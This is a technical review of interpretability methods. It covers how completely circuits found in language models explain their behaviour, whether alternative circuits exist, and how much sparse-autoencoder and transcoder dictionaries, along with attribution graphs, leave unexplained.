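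| Heads kept | Symbol-like labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about the same size | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

For rare-word labels, the model keeps 59% of the margin with the 79 heads, but it keeps 17% with no heads at all. Coverage is 51% for rare words and 59% for symbol-like labels after adjusting for the no-heads baseline in the same way as the benchmark's faithfulness score. The random sets score close to zero, so the result does not come merely from leaving some heads in place.

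With 189 heads, the same score is about 230% for both kinds of label. Gao and Gao describe this circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because the margin no longer falls. The margin rises because many of the heads they replaced normally lower it. The circuit therefore passes as a list of everything that supports the right answer, but it matches the model less closely than keeping no heads does. For symbol-like labels, its margin is 1.44 nats, which is 0.89 from the intact model's 0.55, while the empty set's margin is only 0.69 away. Explaining the intact model's margin would require adding the missing heads that lower it.

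The match was better on prompts with ordinary words as labels, such as "animal" and "food". Gao and Gao separated the part of the margin that follows the examples from the part that follows the words' meanings. With the 189 heads alone, the part that follows the examples was 0.16 nats below its normal value of 2.87. With a random set of heads instead, it fell to zero. The part that follows the words' meanings was nearly as large, but the circuit was not meant to explain it.

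### Why the replacement values change the verdict

The same test gave a very different result when Gao and Gao replaced each head's output with its average over ordinary text. The margins for rare-word labels were then −0.79 with the named heads, −0.83 with a random set and −0.82 with no heads. The two controls show that the test had stopped working, so the −0.79 is not evidence that the circuit explains nothing. The ordinary-text averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' usual outputs than averages over similar prompts, and replacing the outputs of about a thousand heads with them put the model in a state where no set of heads could help.

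Averaging over similar prompts avoids this problem, but the experimenter has to define "similar" carefully. Gao and Gao had stored each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and they first took the replacement values from the next prompt on the list. For arbitrary labels, the next prompt had the same sentences with another pair of labels, so the replaced heads still received information about the right answer. As a result, the 79-head circuit appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on symbol-like labels. With values from a different prompt that used the same labels, it fell short of the intact model by 0.28 nats. For ordinary-word labels, the next prompt had the two labels swapped, so the replacement values supported the wrong answer and made the circuits look worse than they were.

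The result also depends on whether the replacement values come from one other prompt or from an average. With ordinary-word labels, the part of the margin that follows the examples was 0.16 nats below normal with values from one other prompt, but 0.97 nats above normal with averages. The other prompt has the opposite answer half of the time, so if the replaced heads carry evidence about the answer, its values then work against the right one. Averaging mostly cancels that evidence out.

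### Why the layers matter

Whether the circuit counts as complete also depends on which parts of the model the test covers. Gao and Gao replaced heads only at the end of the prompt, so the model processed the rest of the prompt normally and recorded each sentence's class there. Their result therefore applies to how the model reads the classes, not how it stores them.

Researchers looked for what the 79-head circuit lacked by replacing the unnamed heads in one group of layers at a time. For rare-word labels, replacing those in layers 0–19 lowered the margin by 0.29 nats and replacing those in layers 20–27 lowered it by 0.10, but replacing those in layers 28–35 raised it by 0.17. A test of only the last eight layers would therefore miss the clear gap in the first twenty. The separate changes add up to a loss of 0.22 nats, less than half of the 0.47 lost when all the unnamed heads were replaced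 together, so the groups interact.

Gao and Gao treat the early layers, which work out the class of the new sentence, as an input to the circuit rather than part of it. This is reasonable for an account of how the model uses examples, but it leaves out some causes of the answer. They tried to list those causes by ablating all 640 heads in layers 0–19 one at a time. Only one ablation lowered the margin by more than 0.03 nats, and 636 changed it by less than 0.02 in either direction. Adding the four heads with the largest effects to the circuit did not close the gap. The missing coverage in these layers seems to come from hundreds of heads that each contribute a few thousandths of a nat.

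## Different circuits for the same behaviour

A single search returns one circuit, even if the network contains others that would pass the same tests. Language models are too large for the exhaustive searches that found many valid explanations in toy networks, so researchers repeat the single search under slightly different conditions and compare the circuits it returns.

### A penalty on reused connections

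Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that differ from the ones they had already found. They started from DiscoGP, a search method that Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*. DiscoGP gives each connection $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$, which sets the probability $\sigma(l_e)$ of keeping that connection. It adjusts these numbers together by gradient descent and leaves the network's weights unchanged. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) lists three aims of the search: the circuit should reproduce the model's answers, it should be small, and the rest of the network should perform little better than chance.

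Chen and colleagues added a fourth term, which penalises connections that earlier circuits already use:

$$\text{total penalty} = P_1 + w_2 P_2 + w_3 P_3 + \frac{w_4}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

Here $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ are the penalties for missing the three original aims, in the order above. $E$ is the set of all connections, $R$ is the set of connections already used, and $w_2$, $w_3$ and $w_4$ set how much each term counts. To test a circuit, they set every connection outside it to zero. An answer counts as correct if the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

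On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they found these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the network's connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits have 96 connections in common out of 2,351 distinct ones, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 connections. Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting points found circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. The same procedure found pairs of accurate circuits for eight other grammar and code tasks, with overlaps of 5.1% to 11.0%.

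The two IOI circuits differ mainly in how their components are connected. Each uses roughly 70% of the network's components, and the two sets overlap by 64%, compared with about 54% for random sets of the same sizes.

Chen and colleagues then ran a series of 20 searches with the penalty. The circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 connections, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core. However, the number of connections shared by every circuit can only fall or stay the same as circuits are added. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly share no connections, and together they would cover about 14,300 rather than 7,382. The searches therefore kept selecting some of the same connections even though the penalty discouraged it.

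The amount of disagreement also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. With Edge Pruning, another mask-based method, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 6.4% when the search rewarded only the right answer and 34.0% when the circuit had to match the model's whole output distribution. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher figure to connections that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task. We would also expect this difference if circuits that work differently from the model can meet the more lenient criterion.

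### A circuit with three connections

The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits reached over 90% accuracy by themselves. Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest working subset and found a chain of three connections with an accuracy of 86.7%. The first runs from the token vectors to the first MLP block, the second from that block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and the third from that head to the output.

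In this chain, the head probably works differently than it does in the intact model. Wang and colleagues found that the head normally attends to the correct name and lowers that name's logit. In the three-connection circuit, nothing reaches the parts of the head that determine where it attends, so it presumably attends equally to every token. Because the wrong name occurs twice in the prompt, the head would lower that name's logit about twice as much, and the correct name would have the higher logit.

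Chen and colleagues also removed these connections from the full network. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two, or all three, lowered it to about 31%. The separate losses add up to 0.4 percentage points, while the joint loss is 68.8 points, so removing connections one at a time misses nearly all of the effect. It is unclear why removing a second connection does so much damage when removing the first has already broken the chain.

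The three connections seem to matter as a group. Deleting them from the IOI circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded them found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when Chen and colleagues split the prompts by the order of the two names and searched each half separately, they found accurate circuits that used none of the three.

### The Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis

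Chen and colleagues propose the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis, which holds that a language model contains several faithful circuits for a given task, with little overlap between them. Their proof makes four main assumptions:

- Components add their outputs to the residual stream, with no normalisation steps.
- On the task's prompts, each connection contributes a fixed amount to the logits, whichever other connections are present.
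- The model's preferred answer leads every alternative by at least $\gamma$, and each circuit's logits stay within $\gamma/2$ of the model's.
- Two sets of connections with little overlap make nearly the same total contribution to the logits.

If all four assumptions hold, both circuits give the same answers as the model. But the fourth already contains most of the conclusion. Chen and colleagues support this fourth assumption with a counting argument. They divide the possible outputs into small bins and show that if circuits outnumber bins by a large enough factor, two circuits with little overlap must fall in the same bin.

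The number of bins grows exponentially with the number of prompts, so the counting argument cannot guarantee a matching pair on a test set of realistic size. The proof counts one connection for each head and MLP block, which gives 156 in GPT-2 small and at most $2^{156}$ possible circuits. Recording one number per prompt, with two bins per number, produces that many bins with only 156 prompts. The argument also establishes only that two circuits agree with each other, and their agreement with the model comes from the third assumption.

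The second assumption is doubtful too, because these searches remove about 96% of the connections, and effects that add up for small changes may not add up for such a large one. The case for the hypothesis therefore depends mainly on the experiments.

### Changing only how common the words are

Bayat Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different also compute different things. Each of their prompts contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the model has to copy the target word. The task is the same in all five conditions, but the words vary in how often they occur in the training data. Four conditions each use words from a single frequency band, and the fifth samples words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

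The 75 circuits came from running a greedy search on three fresh sets of prompts for each condition in each of the five Pythia models. In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by an average of 36.6%, while circuits from the same band overlapped by only 38.5%. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of specialisation, since most of the difference between circuits came from repeating the search on new prompts.

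They then tested in several ways whether the circuits are interchangeable:

- **Transfer between bands:** They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the same band.
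- **A shared core:** In the four larger models, adding every connection found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the connections common to all five lacked.
- **Patching between bands:** They moved the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

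The patching test uses the intact model, so it does not depend on the quality of any circuit. But it worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. The test shows that the model represents the answer in the same way for common and rare words, which is weaker evidence that it computes the answer in the same way.

To check that these tests can detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to recall an answer memorised in training. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

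The 75 circuits also provide some evidence against independent backup routes. Removing any one of them reduced the model's accuracy on the copying task to at most 0.44%, and usually to zero. A separate route that could do the task on its own should have survived at least some of these removals.

### Unstable estimates and real alternatives

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three kinds of variation that are easy to confuse.

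Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when the search uses a new batch of prompts of the same kind. Part of it comes from the scoring formula. The average gradient in EAP-IG gives every point on the path between the two prompts equal weight, even where the activation hardly moves. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{k}\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

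For example, suppose a connection with activation $a$ contributes $a^2$ to the output, and $a$ stays at 0 for the first half of the path, then rises steadily to 1. The output changes by 1, but the gradient, $2a$, averages 0.5 over the path, so EAP-IG gives a score of 0.5. With enough steps, the new method, CEAP, gives a score of 1.

Wu and colleagues drew four batches of 1,000 prompts for each task and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's overall and were about equally faithful. Some of the apparent variety in circuits is therefore estimation error, which a better method can reduce.

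The variation in circuits between rephrased prompts is harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Random error would not produce this grouping. CEAP also estimates effects in the whole network without optimising a mask, so mask optimisation did not create the differences.

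Sample-wise variance is the large variation in one circuit's faithfulness from prompt to prompt. On one prompt, the error was 20 times as large as the effect the circuit was supposed to reproduce. Wu and colleagues attribute such scores mostly to division by a very small number. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 between two prompts and the circuit's changes by 0.21, the relative error is 20, even though the two changes differ by only 0.2. Extreme scores of this kind are therefore not evidence that the prompt needs a different circuit.

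Overlap alone cannot show that two templates use different mechanisms, so a transfer test is also needed. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran such tests in three models, on 136 pairs of task variants that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one circuit did, and in 7 pairs neither did. The typical overlap was 45% in the 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred and 54% in the 43 where both did, so overlap poorly predicted whether circuits were interchangeable.

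The opposite mistake is also possible, because a single circuit can contain two mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A single search on a mixture of the two tasks returned a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. The number of circuits a search finds therefore doesn't reliably show how many mechanisms there are.

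### Whether the intact model uses each circuit

Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are already active in normal operation, unlike backup heads that take over after an ablation. Their main evidence is that each circuit works when everything else is set to zero. But optimising a mask can produce a working circuit that the network never used. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) describes earlier work in which researchers found accurate subnetworks in networks with random, untrained weights, just by choosing which weights to keep. The search created the ability in those cases, because the full network could not do the task.

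Some results from Chen and colleagues suggest this happened in GPT-2 too. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%. Either B depends on the 96 connections it shares with A, or the other connections in the network stop B from working. Accuracy is also low partly because the search rewards circuits whose removal disables the rest of the network.

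The circuits that avoid the three-connection chain keep all their connections when the chain is removed from the full network, but the network then gets only 31.2% of IOI prompts right. The two name orders are equally common in the test set, so accuracy on either order is at most 62.4%. At least one of these circuits therefore works much better alone than inside the network without the chain, so its success when run alone does not show that the intact model relies on it.

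To decide the question, researchers would need to ablate the circuits separately and together in the full network. Bayat Makou and colleagues likewise say that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could provide specific evidence of parallel pathways. For two circuits such as A and B, the experimenter would leave the shared connections intact and remove only the ones unique to each circuit. The possible explanations predict different results:

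| How the intact model uses the circuits | Remove A's unique connections | Remove B's unique connections | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Little loss | Little loss | Large loss |
| Both contribute and their effects add | Some loss | Some loss | Sum of the two losses |
| Only A matters | Large loss | Little loss | Same as removing A's |
| Only the shared connections matter | Little loss | Little loss | Little loss |

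The experimenter should measure the logit difference, replace the removed connections' values with values from similar prompts, and compare the losses with those from removing random sets of connections of the same size in the same layers. Only the first two results would show that the normal causes are spread across both circuits.

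## What feature dictionaries leave out

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons. If a network stores its features in superposition, a list of neurons can be long even when the network is using only a few features. A feature dictionary lists the features instead, but they never add up exactly to the activations they are meant to describe. The dictionary is therefore incomplete even before anyone selects a circuit from it.

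### How a dictionary learns features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature values, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from the list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, and the function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

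$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f).$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. The second is a penalty for using many features at once, such as the number of active features multiplied by $\lambda$. Some SAEs have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest values.

A transcoder, like the one used to rewrite the one-layer transformer, has the same form as an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from its input. It can therefore replace the block's computation, whereas an SAE describes what an activation contains. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. It is trained to minimise the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

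Reconstruction error has several sources. If an activation combines 60 features and the dictionary can use only 50 at a time, the other ten end up in the error. A rare feature reduces the average error very little, so training may never give it a place in the dictionary. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) recount in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features contained features for only about 60% of them. An activation may also contain something that isn't a sum of a few fixed directions, and a larger dictionary of the same kind might never capture it.

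### Three measures of coverage

The simplest measure of a dictionary's coverage is the share of variance it explains:

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\text{Var}(x)}.$$

The second measure is the loss recovered. The experimenter replaces the activation with its reconstruction, lets the rest of the model run, and compares the loss with the loss after zeroing the activation:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

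The third is the share of the causal effect on a particular behaviour that passes through the features, which is what coverage means for a circuit.

A dictionary can explain most of an activation's variance but little of a behaviour that depends on that activation, or the reverse. Suppose an activation has two independent parts with variances of 99 and 1, and a behaviour depends only on the smaller part. A dictionary that reproduces only the larger part explains 99% of the variance and none of the behaviour. Reproducing only the smaller part would explain all of the behaviour but just 1% of the variance.

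Loss recovered at least depends on what the model does with the activation, but it is measured against a very lenient baseline, the loss after zeroing the activation. In an invented example, the loss is 3.0 nats in the intact model, 3.4 with the reconstruction and 11.0 after zeroing. The dictionary then recovers 95% of the loss, though a rise of 0.4 nats is a lot for a language model. O'Neill and colleagues cite a test in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% as much computation. Loss is also an average over all text, so a dictionary could recover nearly all of it and still lack a feature that a rare behaviour depends on.

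### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, made the first systematic study of the reconstruction error. They used existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. On part of the data, they fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation, then tested it on the rest:

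$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + e_{\text{nonlinear}}.$$

The linear part, $Bx$, accounted for about half of the error vector, though this ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. A linear formula predicted the size of the error better, explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length, and often over 90%.

These results matter because we would expect features that the dictionary has not learned to appear in the linear part of the error. If the dictionary has no feature for direction $w_j$, the error contains $f_j w_j$, and a linear map can usually recover the value $f_j$ from the activation. The cosine similarity between $Bx$ and $x$ was only about 0.5. It would have been close to 1 if the map were only correcting the length of the reconstructions, which were about 10% too short.

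To test whether the two parts differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the SAE for the nonlinear part left 59%. Features from the linear part were also about 5 percentage points easier for a language model to interpret. Both differences are consistent with the linear part containing more missing features, but they are small.

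Larger dictionaries mostly failed on the same contexts as smaller ones. Multiplying a small dictionary's error on each token by a constant was enough to predict a large dictionary's error. In the middle layers, when the number of active features stayed about the same, increasing the size of the dictionary reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error nearly unchanged. If that trend continues, adding features will never bring the error to zero. Choosing the feature values with a slower, more accurate procedure reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5% and also hardly changed the nonlinear error.

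### Whether the network uses the error

To test whether later layers use the error, Engels and colleagues added either its linear or its nonlinear part back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored roughly as much as expected from its size, so the model depends on both.

Engels and colleagues also describe earlier work by Wes Gurnee, who found that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than random changes of the same size did. In later experiments, this gap disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. The errors therefore seem about as harmful as other changes in directions the model uses. Many random directions have little effect on the model.

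*Sparse Feature Circuits* included the errors as separate components in its circuits. Ablating errors in the residual stream did much more damage than ablating errors in MLP and attention outputs. This damage could be deletion, if the error carries information the behaviour needs, or spoofing, if later layers handle the reconstruction badly without the error. Patching in the error from a similar prompt would help separate these two explanations, because it changes the information in the error but keeps its usual size.

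### Dictionaries for a single subject

A dictionary for a narrow subject can devote all its features to that subject. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 activations from the two Gemma 2 models, using 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). They compared these with general-purpose SAEs from Gemma Scope, the collection Engels and colleagues used.

The medical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general ones with similar numbers of active features, and they recovered more of the loss. How much this reduces the error depends on the starting point. For example, if a general dictionary explained 70% of the variance and a medical one explained 85%, the error would be half as large. The remaining error was also harder to predict linearly, which fits the idea that much of the linearly predictable error comes from missing features.

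This is good evidence that general dictionaries lack many features that matter in medicine, but the comparison favours a dictionary trained on text like the test text. We expect the medical dictionary to do worse on law or computer code. O'Neill and colleagues also left building circuits from these features to future work, so it is unclear how much more of any particular behaviour the features explain.

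Whether a dictionary contains a feature can depend on the text it was trained on. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on general text lacked features for a chat model's refusal of requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them. A researcher who searched the first kind of dictionary for the causes of refusal would not find them, however carefully they ranked its features.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

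Ameisen and colleagues used their cross-layer transcoders to trace how a model produces a particular word. They trained the transcoders on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then built a replacement model by substituting the transcoders' predictions for the MLP outputs.

With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in about 50% of cases. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so very easy predictions did not raise the score. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token. The match can be as low as 50% with an error of only 11.5% because errors in one layer change the inputs to the next and accumulate.

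To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back as an error node and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The resulting "local replacement model" produces exactly the same output as the original. This match is not evidence that the features cover the computation, because the error nodes supply whatever the features lack. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match also holds only for the input used to calculate the errors.

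An attribution graph shows how the parts of the local replacement model affect one another. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. The strength of the connection from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so the graph can show what an error affects but not what caused it.

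In one example, a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd capitals and scrambled spelling, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the source of the refusal was impossible to trace.

### Replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of the influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that passes through features rather than starting at error nodes. To calculate it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every connection and scale the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

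$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The replacement score is the sum of the entries of $B$ that run from the tokens to the output logit. The completeness score, which is more lenient, is the average share of a node's input that does not come from errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

Suppose a logit gets 60% of its input from one feature, 10% directly from a token and 30% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from tokens and half from another error node. The replacement score is $0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The completeness score is a weighted average of the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The logit has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.7, and the feature has a weight of 0.6 and a share of 0.5, so the score is $(0.7 + 0.3)/1.6$, or about 0.63.

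Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The completeness scores were similar, at 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with a separate transcoder for each layer, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the gap in replacement scores. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, tokens account for 64% of the influence along paths of two steps, but only 41% along paths of four. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the separate ones.

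Shorter paths are easier to follow but may not match the original model. On a prompt about Denmark's capital, the separate transcoders had a path through seven features, all for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer. If the original model builds up the signal in several steps, the cross-layer transcoder's graph leaves them out, even though it has the better score.

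These scores also don't measure what happens after an ablation. They count positive and negative influences alike, and every feature counts as covered even if nobody understands it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a stricter version that counts only features the researcher has grouped and named.

### How many nodes a graph needs

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so researchers keep only the most influential parts. Ameisen and colleagues report how completeness changes with the number of nodes for one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of the invented "International Advanced Security Group":

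| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

Part of the influence is concentrated in relatively few nodes, and the rest is spread thinly across many. The first 27 nodes reach a completeness of 0.58, while the last 99 add only 0.04. The virtual weights of the one-layer transformer follow the same pattern, but the figures here are for a single prediction.

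Ablations in the original model partly support the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. But when Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, the cosine similarity between the resulting changes was about 0.8 one layer later and fell with each layer after that.

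Ablating features was often not enough to change the model's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues had to set them to negative multiples of their normal values. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism. As with negative doses in the counterweight experiments, a changed answer shows that the features can affect the output, but not that they normally account for most of it.

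### Results from Haiku and a newer model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is judged rather than measured, but it is a useful guide to how the published examples compare with a typical attempt.

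In about half of the rhyming couplets they studied, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the second line's rhyming word before Haiku began writing that line. Suppressing these features changed the word Haiku chose, so the model was planning ahead. In the other couplets, Haiku may not have planned a word, or the dictionary may have had no feature for the word it planned.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base. Its method allows 360 active features per token and lets training decide how to divide them among the model's 36 layers. This left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 27.6% when every layer had the same number of active features. With that equal split, the unexplained share was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 but under 4% in the last layer. Letting training divide the features lowered the share in those middle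 layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

The method had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, so even in a recent dictionary, more than a third of the influence begins at error nodes. The figures are not directly comparable with those for the 18-layer model, because the models and prompts differ. When Zhuo and colleagues trained the transcoders and measured their reconstruction error, they excluded tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of them the first token of a text. Massive activations usually occur at these tokens, so the 27.1% does not measure how well the dictionary reproduces values that can affect the whole network.

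### What the graphs omit about attention

The first attribution graphs treated attention weights as fixed. They could show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the first word. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph showed that Haiku predicted "Sally" because of the earlier "Sally". It didn't explain why the model attended to that word rather than the others. Error nodes mark some of what a graph leaves unexplained, but nothing marks this gap, and it doesn't lower the replacement score.

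Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap. Before normalisation, a head's attention score depends on the product of two activations, one from the current position (the query) and one from the position it might attend to (the key). Writing both as sums of SAE features gives

$$x_q^\top W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, v_i^\top W u_j + \text{terms with a bias or an error}.$$

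Here $W$ is a matrix that belongs to the head, $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the values and directions of the query's features, and $b_j$ and $u_j$ are those of the key's features. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each connection in a graph, to tell which heads to examine.

In the example, the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally" in about 3–10% of Haiku's heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for an aunt. When the researchers held the attention of all other heads fixed, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that other heads normally compensate, as in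 the Hydra effect.

Dictionary errors can matter even more here because the score multiplies two imperfect descriptions. If features supplied a hypothetical 80% of the signal on each side, pairs of features would supply only 64% of the product. Errors also still leave some explanations incomplete. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to an answer that carries a "correct answer" feature. They couldn't fully trace how the model decides which answer is correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other words.

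The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. When the "can't answer" features are suppressed, their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers, but a graph of active features does not include them. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about known and invented people.

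### Ablating fifteen features on the IOI task

A dictionary with almost no reconstruction error can still be a poor catalogue. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the layer 9 residual stream of GPT-2 small, using 2,000 IOI prompts with 16 names. The activations came from the end of each prompt, just before the model gives the name. The SAE explained 99.7% of the variance on new prompts, with about 87 features active at a time.

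Munigety then looked for features that were strongly active when a particular name was the correct answer and weakly active when it was the wrong one, and found at least one for every name. Ablating the fifteen most selective features together lowered the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose the correct name on 98% of the prompts. The fifteen features explained only 31% of the variance.

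Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways, but the choice of features explains much of the small effect, because each feature responds mainly to one name. Ablating one of the top ten lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was correct and had almost no effect on other prompts. The top ten belong to ten different names. If the 16 names are equally common and the features don't interact, ablating all ten should lower the average by $0.67 \times 10/16$, or about 0.42. The measured fall was 0.39, and ablating the next five features as well lowered the average no further. Ablating all fifteen therefore removed only about one relevant feature on a typical prompt.

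This still leaves most of the effect unexplained on prompts where a feature is relevant, since 0.67 is only about 18% of the normal logit difference. Missing features are unlikely to explain the gap at this point in the network, because the dictionary reproduces nearly all of the activation. The explained variance alone doesn't rule them out, though. Running the model with the full reconstruction and measuring the logit difference would test this directly.

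Other features in the dictionary are a more likely source. When Munigety tested names that were not in the training prompts, different features dominated, including one that responded most strongly to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The dictionary had learned these more general features, but the search for selective features had missed them. Among the top ten features, the more selective ones also tended to have smaller causal effects (correlation −0.56), although ten features are too few for a reliable estimate.

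Redundancy may also contribute, because the ablation changes one layer at one position, and heads in later layers can still copy the name from earlier in the sentence. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the selected features remained active, but the effect of ablating them fell by more than half. The model still gave the right names, so it must have relied more on something else. To distinguish redundancy from poor feature selection, an experimenter could ablate every feature that differs between two names, first letting later heads change in response and then holding them at their normal values.

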